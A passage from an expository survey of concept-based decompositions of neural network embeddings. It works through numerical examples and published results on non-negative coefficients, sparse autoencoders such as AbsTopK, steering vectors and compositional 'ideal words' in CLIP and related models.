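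Infinitely many other sums give the same vector. Since the red and blue vectors add up to zero, adding the same number to both coefficients leaves the sum unchanged. For example, adding 0.1 to both turns 0.9 red + 0.6 sphere into 1.0 red + 0.1 blue + 0.6 sphere. Both sums have only non-negative coefficients, so requiring non-negativity would not remove the ambiguity. This applies to any attribute whose concept vectors sum to zero, as centered means of equally common concepts do.

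One way to make the coefficients unique is to keep only vectors that are not weighted sums of the others. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, build a dictionary of CLIP text embeddings this way. They then fit each image with a few of these embeddings and state no restriction on the signs of the coefficients. In the example, such a dictionary could hold red or blue but not both. If it held blue and sphere, the only decomposition of the red sphere would be −0.9 blue + 0.6 sphere, which still uses blue, an absent concept.

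The ambiguity is greater when a method learns the vectors as well as the coefficients. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well, so the reconstruction error cannot be used to tell which of them is meaningful.

Stein and colleagues' restriction removes blue and cube before the fit begins. The only exact sum left is 0.9 red + 0.6 sphere.

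### Vectors that classify correctly but combine badly

Removing the absent concepts determines which sum to report, but it does not show that the concept vectors are good. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of red and blue cubes and spheres. Each concept vector in the drawing perfectly separates the samples that have its concept from those that don't, yet the vectors for red and blue can combine to form "red sphere".

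The four points from the PCA example can reproduce this with numbers. Let the concept vectors be (1, 0.5) for red, (−1, 0.5) for blue and (0.5, 1) for sphere. The samples then have these concept scores:

| Sample | Red score | Blue score | Sphere score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere (1, 1) | 0.95 | −0.32 | 0.95 |
| Red cube (1, −1) | 0.32 | −0.95 | −0.32 |
| Blue sphere (−1, 1) | −0.32 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
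| Blue cube (−1, −1) | −0.95 | 0.32 | −0.95 |

Both red samples score higher for red than either blue sample, and the blue and sphere vectors rank their own samples correctly too. But two different positive sums give the red sphere exactly:

1.5 red + 0.5 blue = (1.5 − 0.5, 0.75 + 0.25) = (1, 1)

2/3 red + 2/3 sphere = (2/3 + 1/3, 1/3 + 2/3) = (1, 1)

The sum of red and blue works because both color vectors lean toward the spheres. Their horizontal parts can cancel, leaving a vector that points straight up, in the direction that separates spheres from cubes. With the unskewed vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), every combination of red and blue would stay on the horizontal axis, so none could reach (1, 1).

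Definition 2.4 does not rule out this fault. It requires a positive sum over the present concepts, such as 2/3 red + 2/3 sphere, but it allows the same embedding to also equal a sum that includes an absent concept. If we add the vector (0.5, −1) for cube, all four samples satisfy the definition and the compositionality score is a perfect 0. Only the coefficients show a problem. The blue cube needs 2 blue + 2 cube, three times the coefficients of the red sphere, although the two samples are equally far from the origin.

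The test is unusually easy to pass in two dimensions, because any two vectors that point along different lines span the whole plane. The test can then fail only if a coefficient is negative. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two skewed vectors would seldom fit so well, but the logical gap remains.

### Concepts that matter through their absence

Each term is easy to interpret when the sum includes only present concepts, because it refers to something true of the input. A negative coefficient for blue is less definite. If red and blue are the only colors, "not blue" means red, but if green is also possible, it could mean red or green. Leaving out absent concepts also assumes that they contribute nothing.

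Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give evidence that absent concepts matter to image classifiers. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the neuron least. They also found examples of neurons that responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed.

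This is consistent with a sum over present concepts. Suppose the vector for the Leonberger, a dog breed, has −1 in some coordinate. The embedding of a border collie picture does not include that −1, so the coordinate is higher than it would be if a Leonberger were also in the picture. The absent breed contributes zero to the embedding, as the restriction requires. But an explanation of why the network classified the picture as a border collie rather than a Leonberger must mention the missing −1, and the list of present concepts leaves it out.

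The omission can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colorful patch and no malignant one did. They applied a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When they added patches to malignant images instead, the corrected network still classified only 17% of them correctly, because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Discouraging the network from using the patch's absence as well raised the figure to 43%.

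A concept-based decomposition can represent an absence if someone defines it as a concept. An attribute with the values "patch" and "no patch" would give "no patch" its own vector, so "no patch" would count as a concept present in a malignant image without a patch. This works only for absences that people think of in advance.

### Are the labels circular?

If labels determine which concepts can enter the sum, decomposing a red sphere into red and sphere may seem only to repeat the labels. This objection is stronger when the concept vectors are averages over the labeled pictures.

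Labels determine which concepts are on the list, but not how well those concepts fit the embedding. The coefficient for red can be zero, and the residual can be large. Stein and colleagues computed the compositionality score for labeled averages and for random vectors, using the same present-concept labels for both. On the CLEVR pictures, the averages scored 3.162 and the random vectors 4.925, where lower is better. On a set of bird photos, the averages scored 0.462 and the random vectors 0.545. The labels alone therefore don't produce a good fit. Still, random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, since they have no connection to the data.

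A more demanding check is to fit each embedding with the wrong labels. Labeling the red sphere at (0.9, 0.6) as blue leaves a residual of 0.9 in the non-negative fit. With negative coefficients, the wrong label would fit as well as the right one. So for an attribute with two opposite vectors, answering the circularity objection depends on the sign constraint as well as the labels.

A decomposition can also be tested on information that its training labels leave out. Li and colleagues learned several vectors for each concept and forced their coefficients to zero in every training image that lacked the concept. They trained with broad labels such as "animal", but none for dogs or other specific animals. They then extracted the "animal" part of each new image's embedding and used it to search for pictures of the same kind of animal. Across all the concepts in MS COCO, a collection of everyday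 photos, average precision among the top 20 results rose from 0.694 with whole CLIP embeddings to 0.785 with the extracted parts. The vectors had preserved finer distinctions than those in the labels. The search still required someone to specify which broad concept the query contained.

These results counter the objection that the fit is true by definition, but people still choose the concepts. Rocchi and colleagues accept a similar limit when they use human-labeled concepts to evaluate learned dictionaries. They treat the labels as a partial reference that reflects human choices and biases, and check whether a few learned vectors can rebuild the labeled concepts. They don't expect every learned vector to match a labeled concept.

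## What positive coefficients add

Requiring positive coefficients keeps the red sphere at (0.9, 0.6) from fitting the label "blue" as well as it fits "red". The dictionary of concept vectors determines what else the requirement rules out, and for some dictionaries it rules out nothing. Some researchers also object that the requirement separates concepts that belong together, such as "man" and "woman".

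### The cone and the span

Rocchi and colleagues define the concept cone of a dictionary as the set of all non-negative combinations of its concept vectors. The span also includes vectors that need negative coefficients. For the earlier vectors a = (4, 0) and b = (1, 1), the span is the whole plane, while the cone is the 45-degree wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. The point (1, 2), which needed a coefficient of −0.25 for a, lies above the diagonal, so it is outside the cone. Its best non-negative fit, (1.5, 1.5), is the closest point on the edge of the wedge.

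Adding two vectors in the cone, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another vector in the cone. Multiplying by −1 usually gives a vector outside it. When n concept vectors are at right angles to each other, the possible sign patterns of the coefficients divide the vectors' span into 2ⁿ equal pieces, and the cone is one of them. With two concepts, the cone is a quarter of the plane, and with six, it is 1/64 of a six-dimensional space.

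The labels restrict the sum much more than positive coefficients do. Two labeled concepts confine the sum to a plane within the several hundred dimensions of a CLIP embedding, and requiring positive coefficients keeps only part of that plane. The sign still matters when different pairs of labels give the same plane, as "red, sphere" and "blue, cube" do in the running example.

Non-negative coefficients are also common outside Stein and colleagues' definition. Rocchi and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders produce them, as do concept bottleneck models, which predict human-labeled concepts and then classify the input from those predictions. In both cases, the designers choose a function whose output cannot be negative. Most sparse autoencoders use a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and bottleneck models use a function with values between 0 and 1. The lack of negative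 coefficients in their results is therefore not evidence about the network. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls non-negativity "a common but non-essential choice", which reflects the idea that each component should contribute in one direction.

### Why an explanation should not subtract

Bhalla and colleagues give the fullest argument for requiring non-negative coefficients. They start from the premise that a decomposition should build an embedding out of the concepts the input contains, as a caption lists what is in a picture. This premise is more convincing for describing an input than for explaining a classifier's decision, which may depend on a concept being absent.

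They next assume that a negative amount of a concept usually has no clear meaning. It is hard to say what the opposite of "tiger" would be, for example, although "day" has one. Li and colleagues argue similarly that, because CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, a vector that points the opposite way might represent the negation of a concept or just a dissimilar image. They therefore count a concept as included only when its coefficient is positive.

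*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) provides some evidence for this premise. It describes a method for generating a short description of each vector that a sparse autoencoder has learned from a language model. Reversing the vector for "lessons learned" changed the description to "lesson plan", and reversing the vector for "recent events" changed it to "dates and years". The new descriptions are related to the old ones but are not their opposites. These are selected examples, so they show that a reversed vector can fail to mean the opposite but not how often this happens.

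The last premise is that even when a concept has an opposite, the opposite's vector is not the concept's vector multiplied by −1. If it were, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −1. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CLIP's text embeddings, using 71 pairs of antonyms. They also compared the embedding of each concept in their vocabulary with the embedding of the same concept preceded by "not".

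| Pair | Average similarity before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Concept and "not" plus the concept | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Neither kind of pair has a similarity close to −1. On average, a concept and its negation are even more similar than an image and its caption. Adding "not" evidently changes a CLIP text embedding very little, so it doesn't provide a usable vector for the absence of a concept either.

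The antonym result has a simple geometric reading. Suppose "hot" and "cold" have vectors of length 1 and the average similarity after centering, 0.14. We can write them as

hot = s + d and cold = s − d,

where s is half their sum and d is half their difference. The shared part s has a length of 0.75, and the contrasting part d has a length of 0.66. Multiplying "hot" by −1 gives −s − d, which reverses the shared part as well as the contrast. The result has a similarity of −0.14 with "cold", so it points slightly away from the concept it was supposed to represent.

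*semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analyzing questionnaire wording, describes the same problem for statements that make opposite claims. Multiplying a statement's embedding by −1 also reverses the features that all sentences share, so the result points away from the statement's whole topic. Centering is not enough, because it removes only what the whole collection has in common and leaves what the two opposites share.

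This is good evidence against subtracting the vector for a word, but weaker evidence against negative coefficients in general. The vector d is meaningful in both directions, since adding it to s gives "hot" and subtracting it gives "cold". A dictionary that contained s and d instead of the vectors for "hot" and "cold" would need a negative coefficient to represent "cold".

### When positivity rules out nothing

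Non-negative coefficients do not prevent concepts from canceling one another, because the vectors themselves can point in opposing directions. The centered means of equally common colors sum to zero, so

−R(red) = R(green) + R(blue).

The vectors for red, green and blue sum to zero, so positive amounts of green and blue can replace any negative amount of red, and the same holds for the other two colors. The cone of the three colors is therefore their whole span. Any signed combination can be made non-negative by adding the absolute value of its most negative coefficient to all three coefficients. This leaves the sum unchanged because it adds a multiple of zero.

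With the vectors from the earlier table, (2, −1) for red, (−1, 2) for green and (−1, −1) for blue, consider the signed combination

1 red − 2 green + 0 blue = (4, −5).

Adding 2 to each coefficient gives

3 red + 0 green + 2 blue = (6 − 2, −3 − 2) = (4, −5).

The cone still equals the span when the colors are not equally common. The sum of the vectors weighted by the number of pictures of each color is zero, so we can make any coefficients non-negative by adding a large enough multiple of those numbers to them. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change this, because the cone depends only on their directions. In general, the cone equals the span exactly when some combination with strictly positive coefficients gives zero. Conversely, if the cone is the whole span, it contains the negative of every concept vector. We can write each negative as a non-negative combination, move all the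 terms to one side, and add up the equations to get a strictly positive combination equal to zero.

This is why non-negativity alone left the decomposition of the red sphere ambiguous in the two-color example. Its embedding equals

(0.9 + t) red + t blue + (0.6 + s) sphere + s cube

for every t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0, where s is now just a number. Setting t = 10 gives 10.9 red and 10 blue, which is an exact, non-negative and useless description of a red sphere. Every other point in the plane has such descriptions too, so no embedding in the plane could fail the test.

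Positivity becomes informative once something limits which concepts can be used. If labels exclude blue and cube, then t and s must be zero, and only embeddings in the upper-right quadrant have a non-negative decomposition. Another possible limit is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The total here is 1.5 + 2t + 2s, which is smallest when t and s are both zero. The penalty alone could not distinguish red from negative blue, but combined with positivity it selects red and sphere.

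However, a penalty is less reliable than labels. With three colors, an embedding equal to −R(red) has the non-negative decomposition 1 green + 1 blue. No other non-negative decomposition has a smaller penalty, so minimizing the penalty gives two colors even if every object in the dataset has only one.

The same argument applies to the 15,000 text embeddings that Bhalla and colleagues use to decompose CLIP's image embeddings. Centering makes the text embeddings sum to zero, and rescaling each one afterwards doesn't change their cone, so the cone is their whole span. If they span all 512 dimensions, as is likely with so many, every image embedding has an exact non-negative decomposition. The result is selective because of the penalty, which typically leaves 5 to 20 concepts.

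Before centering, the constraint that coefficients be non-negative is too strict, because non-negative sums of the text embeddings stay in the narrow region those embeddings occupy, away from the image embeddings. Centering loosens the constraint so much that it excludes nothing by itself.

### Two experiments that allowed negative weights

When Bhalla and colleagues repeated their decomposition with negative weights allowed, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original embeddings improved slightly, but agreement with human captions got worse. To measure agreement, they removed common function words from the captions, embedded the remaining words with CLIP, and computed the Hausdorff distance between their embeddings and those of the concepts with nonzero weights. This distance is large if any member of one set is far from every member of the other.

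They explain the drop by noting that concepts with negative weights are often absent from the image, so people are unlikely to mention them. This supports requiring positive weights if the aim is to produce something like a caption. But the measure counts every concept with a nonzero weight and ignores the sign, so a decomposition that correctly subtracted "snow" from a beach scene would lose points for it. The result does not show that negative weights misrepresent the embedding, and the slightly better reconstruction suggests that they capture a little more of it.

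Li and colleagues tested the effect of the coefficients' sign with their image search, which does not involve captions and uses only the part of an embedding built from the vectors for one broad concept, such as "animal". If the query is a picture of a dog, a general search counts any animal as correct, while a fine-grained search counts only other dogs. They trained one autoencoder version of the method with non-negative coefficients and another with coefficients of either sign. The figures below are the average precision among the top 20 results on MS COCO. The first three networks are versions of CLIP, and DINOv2 is a vision model trained without captions.

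| Image network | General, non-negative | General, signed | Fine-grained, non-negative | Fine-grained, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.941 | 0.905 | 0.746 | 0.616 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.959 | 0.927 | 0.765 | 0.646 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.810 | 0.664 |
| DINOv2 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.787 | 0.700 |

The signed version did worse in every row and in every comparison on the four other datasets, though once by only 0.002. The loss is much larger for fine-grained searches. With ViT-L/14, the signed version scores 0.664 on these, below the 0.694 for whole embeddings. On general searches it scores 0.936, still well above the 0.794 for whole embeddings. The signed "animal" part evidently separates animals from other things but loses much of the difference between one animal and another.

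However, the experiment changes more than the sign of the coefficients. To allow negative coefficients, Li and colleagues removed the ReLU from the encoder, the part of the network that computes the coefficients. The ReLU can also switch a vector off by setting its coefficient to zero, so that pictures of dogs and pictures of birds use different "animal" vectors. Without it, the "animal" part is the same linear formula for every image, plus a constant. Either change could explain the loss of fine detail. Separating the two effects would require an encoder that can produce negative coefficients and also set coefficients to zero.

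### One vector for two opposite concepts

Some sparse autoencoders already allow negative coefficients, and their designers make the main case against non-negativity. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that many concepts have two meaningful poles, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. Ideally, a dictionary would have one vector for each such axis and use the coefficient's sign to indicate the pole. A non-negative dictionary needs two vectors for each axis, pointing in opposite directions, and nothing in the dictionary links them.

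They also argue that sparsity gives no reason to forbid negative coefficients. The classical problem of rebuilding a vector from a few dictionary vectors allows coefficients of either sign. Zhu and colleagues show that the encoders of common sparse autoencoders each correspond to one step of a standard algorithm for that problem, with a non-negativity condition added. One of these encoders, TopK, computes a number for every vector in the dictionary and keeps the k largest. Dropping the non-negativity condition gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k numbers largest in absolute value, along with their signs. Given 3, −5 and 1 with k = 1, TopK keeps 3 and AbsTopK keeps −5.

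In pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK coefficient was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, AbsTopK generally rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than TopK with the same number of active vectors. Zhu and colleagues also used the learned vectors to make two of the models safer, at two layers each. AbsTopK scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than TopK on the safety test HarmBench and preserved more of the models' general knowledge, scoring 0.7 to 2.5 points higher on MMLU.

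How much a signed dictionary reduces the number of vectors needed depends on the geometry of the embeddings. If "man" and "woman" are exact opposites, one signed vector replaces two. But if they share a large "person" component, as CLIP's antonyms share a topic, both dictionaries need two vectors. The non-negative dictionary contains "man" and "woman", and the signed one contains "person" and "gender", so representing a man takes one vector in the non-negative dictionary and two in the signed one.

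A signed coefficient also makes zero harder to interpret. On a signed gender vector, a picture of an empty road and a picture of a man beside a woman could both have a coefficient of zero. With separate coefficients for "man" and "woman", the road picture can have zero for both and the other picture can have a positive value for both, as long as the two vectors are not exact opposites.

Later results support only part of the case for AbsTopK. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared AbsTopK with TopK on the language model Pythia-160M and on DINOv2. They trained each autoencoder several times to see whether it found the same vectors each time.

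| Measure | Pythia-160M, TopK | Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | DINOv2, TopK | DINOv2, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Similarity of vectors between runs | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| Overlap of active vectors between runs | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.519 | 0.524 |

Here the signed version reconstructed the embeddings less accurately, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' finding. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain this. The gain in stability favors signed coefficients, because a dictionary that changes from run to run is hard to treat as a description of the network. On artificial data, AbsTopK was much better at both reconstruction and stability, but the researchers had generated those data with signed coefficients.

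The two papers also disagree about how well AbsTopK does on a test of control, which removes an unwanted association from a classifier by setting the relevant coefficients to zero. Zhu and colleagues report marked gains for AbsTopK, whereas Nelson and colleagues measured 0.330 for AbsTopK and 0.381 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues note that the test may favor TopK because a zero in a non-negative code clearly means that the concept is absent.

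Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, looked more closely at what the two signs of a coefficient mean. Their encoder sets a coefficient to zero unless it is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 signed vectors at three places in each of two language models, and compared them with non-negative dictionaries twice as large. The smaller dictionaries rebuilt the embeddings about as well, with R² at most 0.025 lower, and had far fewer unused vectors.

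A blinded audit found little sign that this saving comes from pairing opposite concepts. Judges could seldom name an opposition between the inputs that made a coefficient positive and those that made it negative. One coefficient, for example, had one sign for text about Parent Revolution, an education group, and the other for text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. The judges had no more success with pairs of nearly opposite vectors from the non-negative dictionaries. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that using both signs mainly saves space. However, raising and lowering a single signed coefficient did push the model's behavior in opposite ways, which the pairs from the non-negative dictionaries did not do.

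The audit therefore supports Bhalla and colleagues' premise that negative amounts of a concept rarely have a clear meaning, even in dictionaries designed to use them. It does not show that non-negative dictionaries describe the network better. The non-negativity constraint can itself produce pairs of opposite vectors. If embeddings vary in both directions along a line through the origin, a non-negative dictionary needs both vectors to cover it, whatever the line represents. Dorrell likewise attributes the opposite pairs that sparse autoencoders learn to the training objective, so such a pair is not evidence that the network stores two separate concepts.

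This dispute matters much less for Stein and colleagues' definition. Their dictionary has a named vector for each value of an attribute, and the label determines which one to use. When an attribute has two values with exactly opposite vectors, 0.5 R(woman) and −0.5 R(man) are the same vector. Requiring a positive coefficient determines which name appears in the explanation, but the dictionary then needs a redundant entry.

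### Subtracting one embedding from another

Negative coefficients are harder to avoid when the vector being decomposed is a difference between embeddings. For example, researchers can change a language model's behavior by adding a steering vector to its internal embeddings. They often make this vector by averaging the embeddings of prompts that show a given behavior and subtracting the average for prompts that do not. If each average is a non-negative sum of concept vectors, subtracting the averages also subtracts their coefficients, so any concept with a larger coefficient in the second average has a negative coefficient in the difference.

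In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) examined a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the learned vectors that were active on prompts with or without this behavior, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without it. A non-negative autoencoder cannot give these vectors negative coefficients when decomposing the steering vector, so they appear irrelevant.

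The constraint can also make an irrelevant concept appear important. One learned vector, number 14004, was strongly active on the prompts without corrigible behavior and not on the others, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Another, number 3517, was rarely active on either set, but its cosine similarity with 14004 was −0.82. The steering vector therefore pointed toward 3517, and the autoencoder gave 3517 a positive coefficient.

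The same thing happens with colored shapes when red is the direction (1, 0) and blue is (−1, 0). Subtracting a blue sphere at (−0.9, 0.6) from a red sphere at (0.9, 0.6) leaves (1.8, 0). Subtracting their coefficients gives 0.9 red − 0.9 blue, which shows that red replaced blue. A non-negative fit to (1.8, 0) with the smallest total coefficient gives 1.8 red, which leaves out blue.

Besides the problem with sign, steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary embeddings. The encoder adds fixed numbers that suit ordinary embeddings, and these overwhelmed the steering vector that Mayne and colleagues tested. When they gave the autoencoder a vector of zeros instead, four of its five most active concepts were the same. They suggest that decomposing the two sets of embeddings separately and then subtracting the coefficients might solve both problems. Each decomposition would be non-negative,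 and negative numbers would appear only in the comparison. They had not yet tested this, and they warn that decomposing twice could increase the error.

Their argument is compatible with non-negative decompositions of individual embeddings, since it starts by assuming them. But a centered embedding is also a difference, between one input's embedding and the dataset's mean. With three equally common colors, the centered vector for red is

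R(red) = mean of red − (mean of red + mean of green + mean of blue) / 3
= 2/3 mean of red − 1/3 mean of green − 1/3 mean of blue.

Adding centered red with a positive coefficient of 1 also subtracts some green and some blue, because centering has already subtracted some of each from the red concept vector.

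## What grouping concepts into attributes adds

Stein and colleagues define a sum that takes exactly one concept from each attribute. Requiring only positive coefficients would still allow 10.9 red + 10 blue + 0.6 sphere as a description of a red sphere. The attribute rule excludes this sum and any other with two colors.

Labels normally determine which color and shape to use, but the rule is informative even without them. Two colors and two shapes give four permitted pairs. These are the best non-negative fits to the red sphere at (0.9, 0.6):

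| Permitted pair | Best fit | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|
| Red, sphere | 0.9 red + 0.6 sphere | 0 |
| Red, cube | 0.9 red | 0.6 |
| Blue, sphere | 0.6 sphere | 0.9 |
| Blue, cube | Both coefficients zero | 1.08 |

Only the correct pair fits exactly.

The rule also handles a case that a penalty on the total size of the coefficients gets wrong. Suppose the color vectors are red (2, −1), green (−1, 2) and blue (−1, −1). The embedding (−2, 1) is minus the red vector, and it equals green + blue exactly. If only one color may be used, the closest fit is 0.8 green, which leaves a residual of 1.34, more than half the embedding's length of 2.24. The residual should be large, because no single color produces this embedding.

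The skewed vectors that allowed 1.5 red + 0.5 blue to equal a red sphere are a harder test of the rule. The rule excludes that sum, and of the four color-shape pairs, only red and sphere can produce the embedding with positive coefficients. But the vectors are still just as skewed, and the rule only excludes explanations that rely on the skew.

### When the coefficients are unique

Suppose two sets of coefficients, λ and λ′, give the same embedding from the same selected concepts. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

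Σ (λ(c) − λ′(c)) R(c) = 0.

Vectors are linearly independent if a weighted sum of them equals zero only when every weight is zero. If the selected concept vectors are linearly independent, every difference λ(c) − λ′(c) must be zero, so the two sets of coefficients are the same.

If the selected vectors are linearly dependent, there are weights μ(c), not all zero, for which Σ μ(c) R(c) = 0. When the coefficients are strictly positive, adding a small enough multiple of these weights keeps them positive and leaves the sum unchanged, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit. An exact decomposition is therefore unique if and only if the selected vectors are linearly independent.

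The centered means of red, green and blue are never linearly independent, since they sum to zero. Using only one of the colors removes this dependence, but there can be others. If every large object in a dataset is metal and every metal object is large, the two concepts have the same mean embedding. An embedding equal to 0.8 R(large) then also equals 0.3 R(large) + 0.5 R(metal), and no calculation can determine how much of it comes from size and how much from material. The concepts are also linearly dependent whenever there are more attributes than dimensions.

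Vectors that are almost dependent give unique but unstable coefficients. With the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the embedding (1, 0.05) has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. Moving the embedding to (1, 0.08) changes the coefficients to 0.2 and 0.8. Keeping attributes at right angles to each other prevents this instability.

The choice of concepts is also unique under a stronger condition, that no nonzero vector in the span of one attribute's vectors is a sum of vectors from the spans of the others. An embedding then splits into a color part and a shape part in only one way. The color part is a positive multiple of one color's vector, which identifies the color as long as no two color vectors point in the same direction.

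### Thirty vectors for a thousand combinations

Suppose there are k = 3 attributes (color, shape and material) with n = 10 concepts each, for a total of n·k = 30 concept vectors. Choosing one concept from each attribute gives nᵏ = 1,000 combinations. A fourth attribute with ten concepts would add ten vectors and multiply the number of combinations by ten. If the three vectors could come from any attributes, there would be 4,060 ways to choose them from the original 30, but most of these choices, such as three colors and no shape, would be meaningless as descriptions of one object.

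Describing 1,000 combinations with 30 vectors requires a strong assumption about the network. The mean embeddings of the combinations could span all 512 dimensions of a CLIP space, but if each mean is a sum of attribute vectors, the means span at most 27 dimensions after centering. This is because the centered vectors of each of the three attributes span at most nine. Trager and colleagues prove the corresponding bound before centering, which is 28, and point out that a generic collection of embeddings will not satisfy it.

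In their paper on generalization, Uselis and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can recognize every concept in every combination only if the embedding has at least k dimensions. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of concepts per attribute, so three dimensions could be enough to tell the 1,000 combinations apart.

Trager and colleagues sped up classification by using fewer vectors. Their dataset of everyday objects in various states has 28,175 possible pairs of state and object, and the usual CLIP method compares each image with a caption for every pair. Because the dot product of an image with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, they could use 360 vectors instead, one for each state and one for each object. Accuracy on the full pair rose from 7.7% to 11.5% on this dataset and fell from 12.4% to 10.8% on the shoe dataset. Replacing the captions with sums therefore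 loses little of the information that CLIP uses for this task, although accuracy is low with both methods.

### Ideal words and fixed weights

Trager and colleagues call these vectors "ideal words". Their model for a caption such as "green house" is

z = u₀ + u(green) + u(house),

where u₀ is the mean embedding and every weight is one. The model holds exactly only if changing one attribute always moves the embedding by the same amount. Going from "red" to "green" must have the same effect on a bike as on a house.

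The ideal words come from averaging. Take four captions with the embeddings in this table:

| Caption | Embedding | Sum of ideal words |
|---|---|---|
| Red bike | (5, 5) | (4.5, 5) |
| Red house | (5, 1) | (5.5, 1) |
| Green bike | (1, 5) | (1.5, 5) |
| Green house | (3, 1) | (2.5, 1) |

The mean of all four embeddings is (3.5, 3). The two green captions have a mean of (2, 3), and subtracting the overall mean gives u(green) = (−1.5, 0). The same steps give (1.5, 0) for red, (−0.5, 2) for bike and (0.5, −2) for house. The last column shows the sum of the overall mean and the two ideal words for each caption.

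Every sum misses by 0.5 because the change from red to green moves the bike by (−4, 0) but the house by only (−2, 0), and the ideal words use the average, (−3, 0), for both. Trager and colleagues also allow unequal weights in the averages, so that an unusual phrase such as "green house" can count for less.

They checked the meaning of the resulting vectors with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text embeddings. They replaced the embedding of "a photo of a green house" with the sum of its ideal words, computed from captions that combined five colors with four objects. "Green" then referred to the color, because it does with most objects. This demonstration is qualitative, but it shows that averaging can remove a meaning specific to one phrase.

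Stein and colleagues' free coefficients would fit all four captions exactly. After subtracting the mean, each embedding is a weighted sum of its two ideal words if the color has a coefficient of 1.33 for bikes and 0.67 for houses. The error under fixed weights becomes a difference in how strongly each caption expresses its color. The fit is exact partly because the example has only two dimensions. In a larger space, a free coefficient can change the length of the color's contribution but not its direction. If the embedding of "green house" also reflected glass and plants, those would remain in the residual.

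With fixed weights, the length of a vector also measures how far the concept moves the embedding. Trager and colleagues found that switching between "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" moved the embedding less than other changes did, as expected for phrases that mean nearly the same thing. With free coefficients, the length of a concept vector is arbitrary, and the coefficients contain this information instead.

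### Mixtures within an attribute

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a looser rule, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, for the embeddings that a vision transformer computes for the patches of an image. They divide a dictionary of vectors, called archetypes, into groups. For each patch, a few groups are active, and each active group contributes a convex mixture of its archetypes, meaning a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The patch's embedding is the sum of these mixtures. For example, the embedding of a patch showing a rabbit might combine a mixture of animal archetypes, a mixture of color archetypes and a mixture of texture archetypes.

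The convex mixtures of three colors fill a triangle with the colors at its corners. Adding every point of one such shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, after which the hypothesis is named. The three models allow a color attribute to contribute different things:

| Model | Contribution of the color attribute | Possible contributions with three colors |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | One color, with any positive coefficient | Three rays from the origin |
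| Trager and colleagues | One color, with a weight of one | Three points |
| Fel and colleagues | A mixture of colors, with weights adding up to 1 | A filled triangle |

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives each point in the triangle only one set of weights, even when more than one color is allowed at a time. Since the three centered colors sum to zero, 1 red equals 1.1 red + 0.1 green + 0.1 blue, but the second set of weights adds up to 1.3, so it is not a convex mixture.

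The main theoretical argument comes from attention, which a transformer uses to move information between patches. An attention head computes a value vector for each patch and takes a weighted average of these vectors. The softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head's output is a convex mixture. A transformer runs several heads in parallel, multiplies each output by a matrix, and adds the results. The matrix changes the vectors but not their weights, so the total is a sum of convex mixtures, one per head.

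This proof is sound for the attention step, but it does not show that the groups correspond to attributes. An attention head mixes vectors from the current image, whereas an archetype for "brown" would have to be the same in every image. The proof also does not cover the network's later nonlinear layers.

To look for signs of the proposed geometry in DINOv2, Fel and colleagues approximated the patch embeddings within an image as convex mixtures of a few archetypes. Ten archetypes gave a lower error than a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 vectors, eight of them active per patch. The comparison favors the archetypes in one respect, because they are fitted anew to each image while the autoencoder uses the same dictionary for all images. It also uses only one group of archetypes, so it provides no evidence that embeddings are sums of mixtures from several groups.

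They also found that the archetypes formed clusters that tended to be active together, as expected if they belonged to groups. Straight lines between two patch embeddings quickly left the region where real embeddings lie, while paths through neighboring embeddings stayed close to it. This last result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The hypothesis fits this result only if different patches use different groups, which it allows, or if real embeddings fill only part of the shape. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

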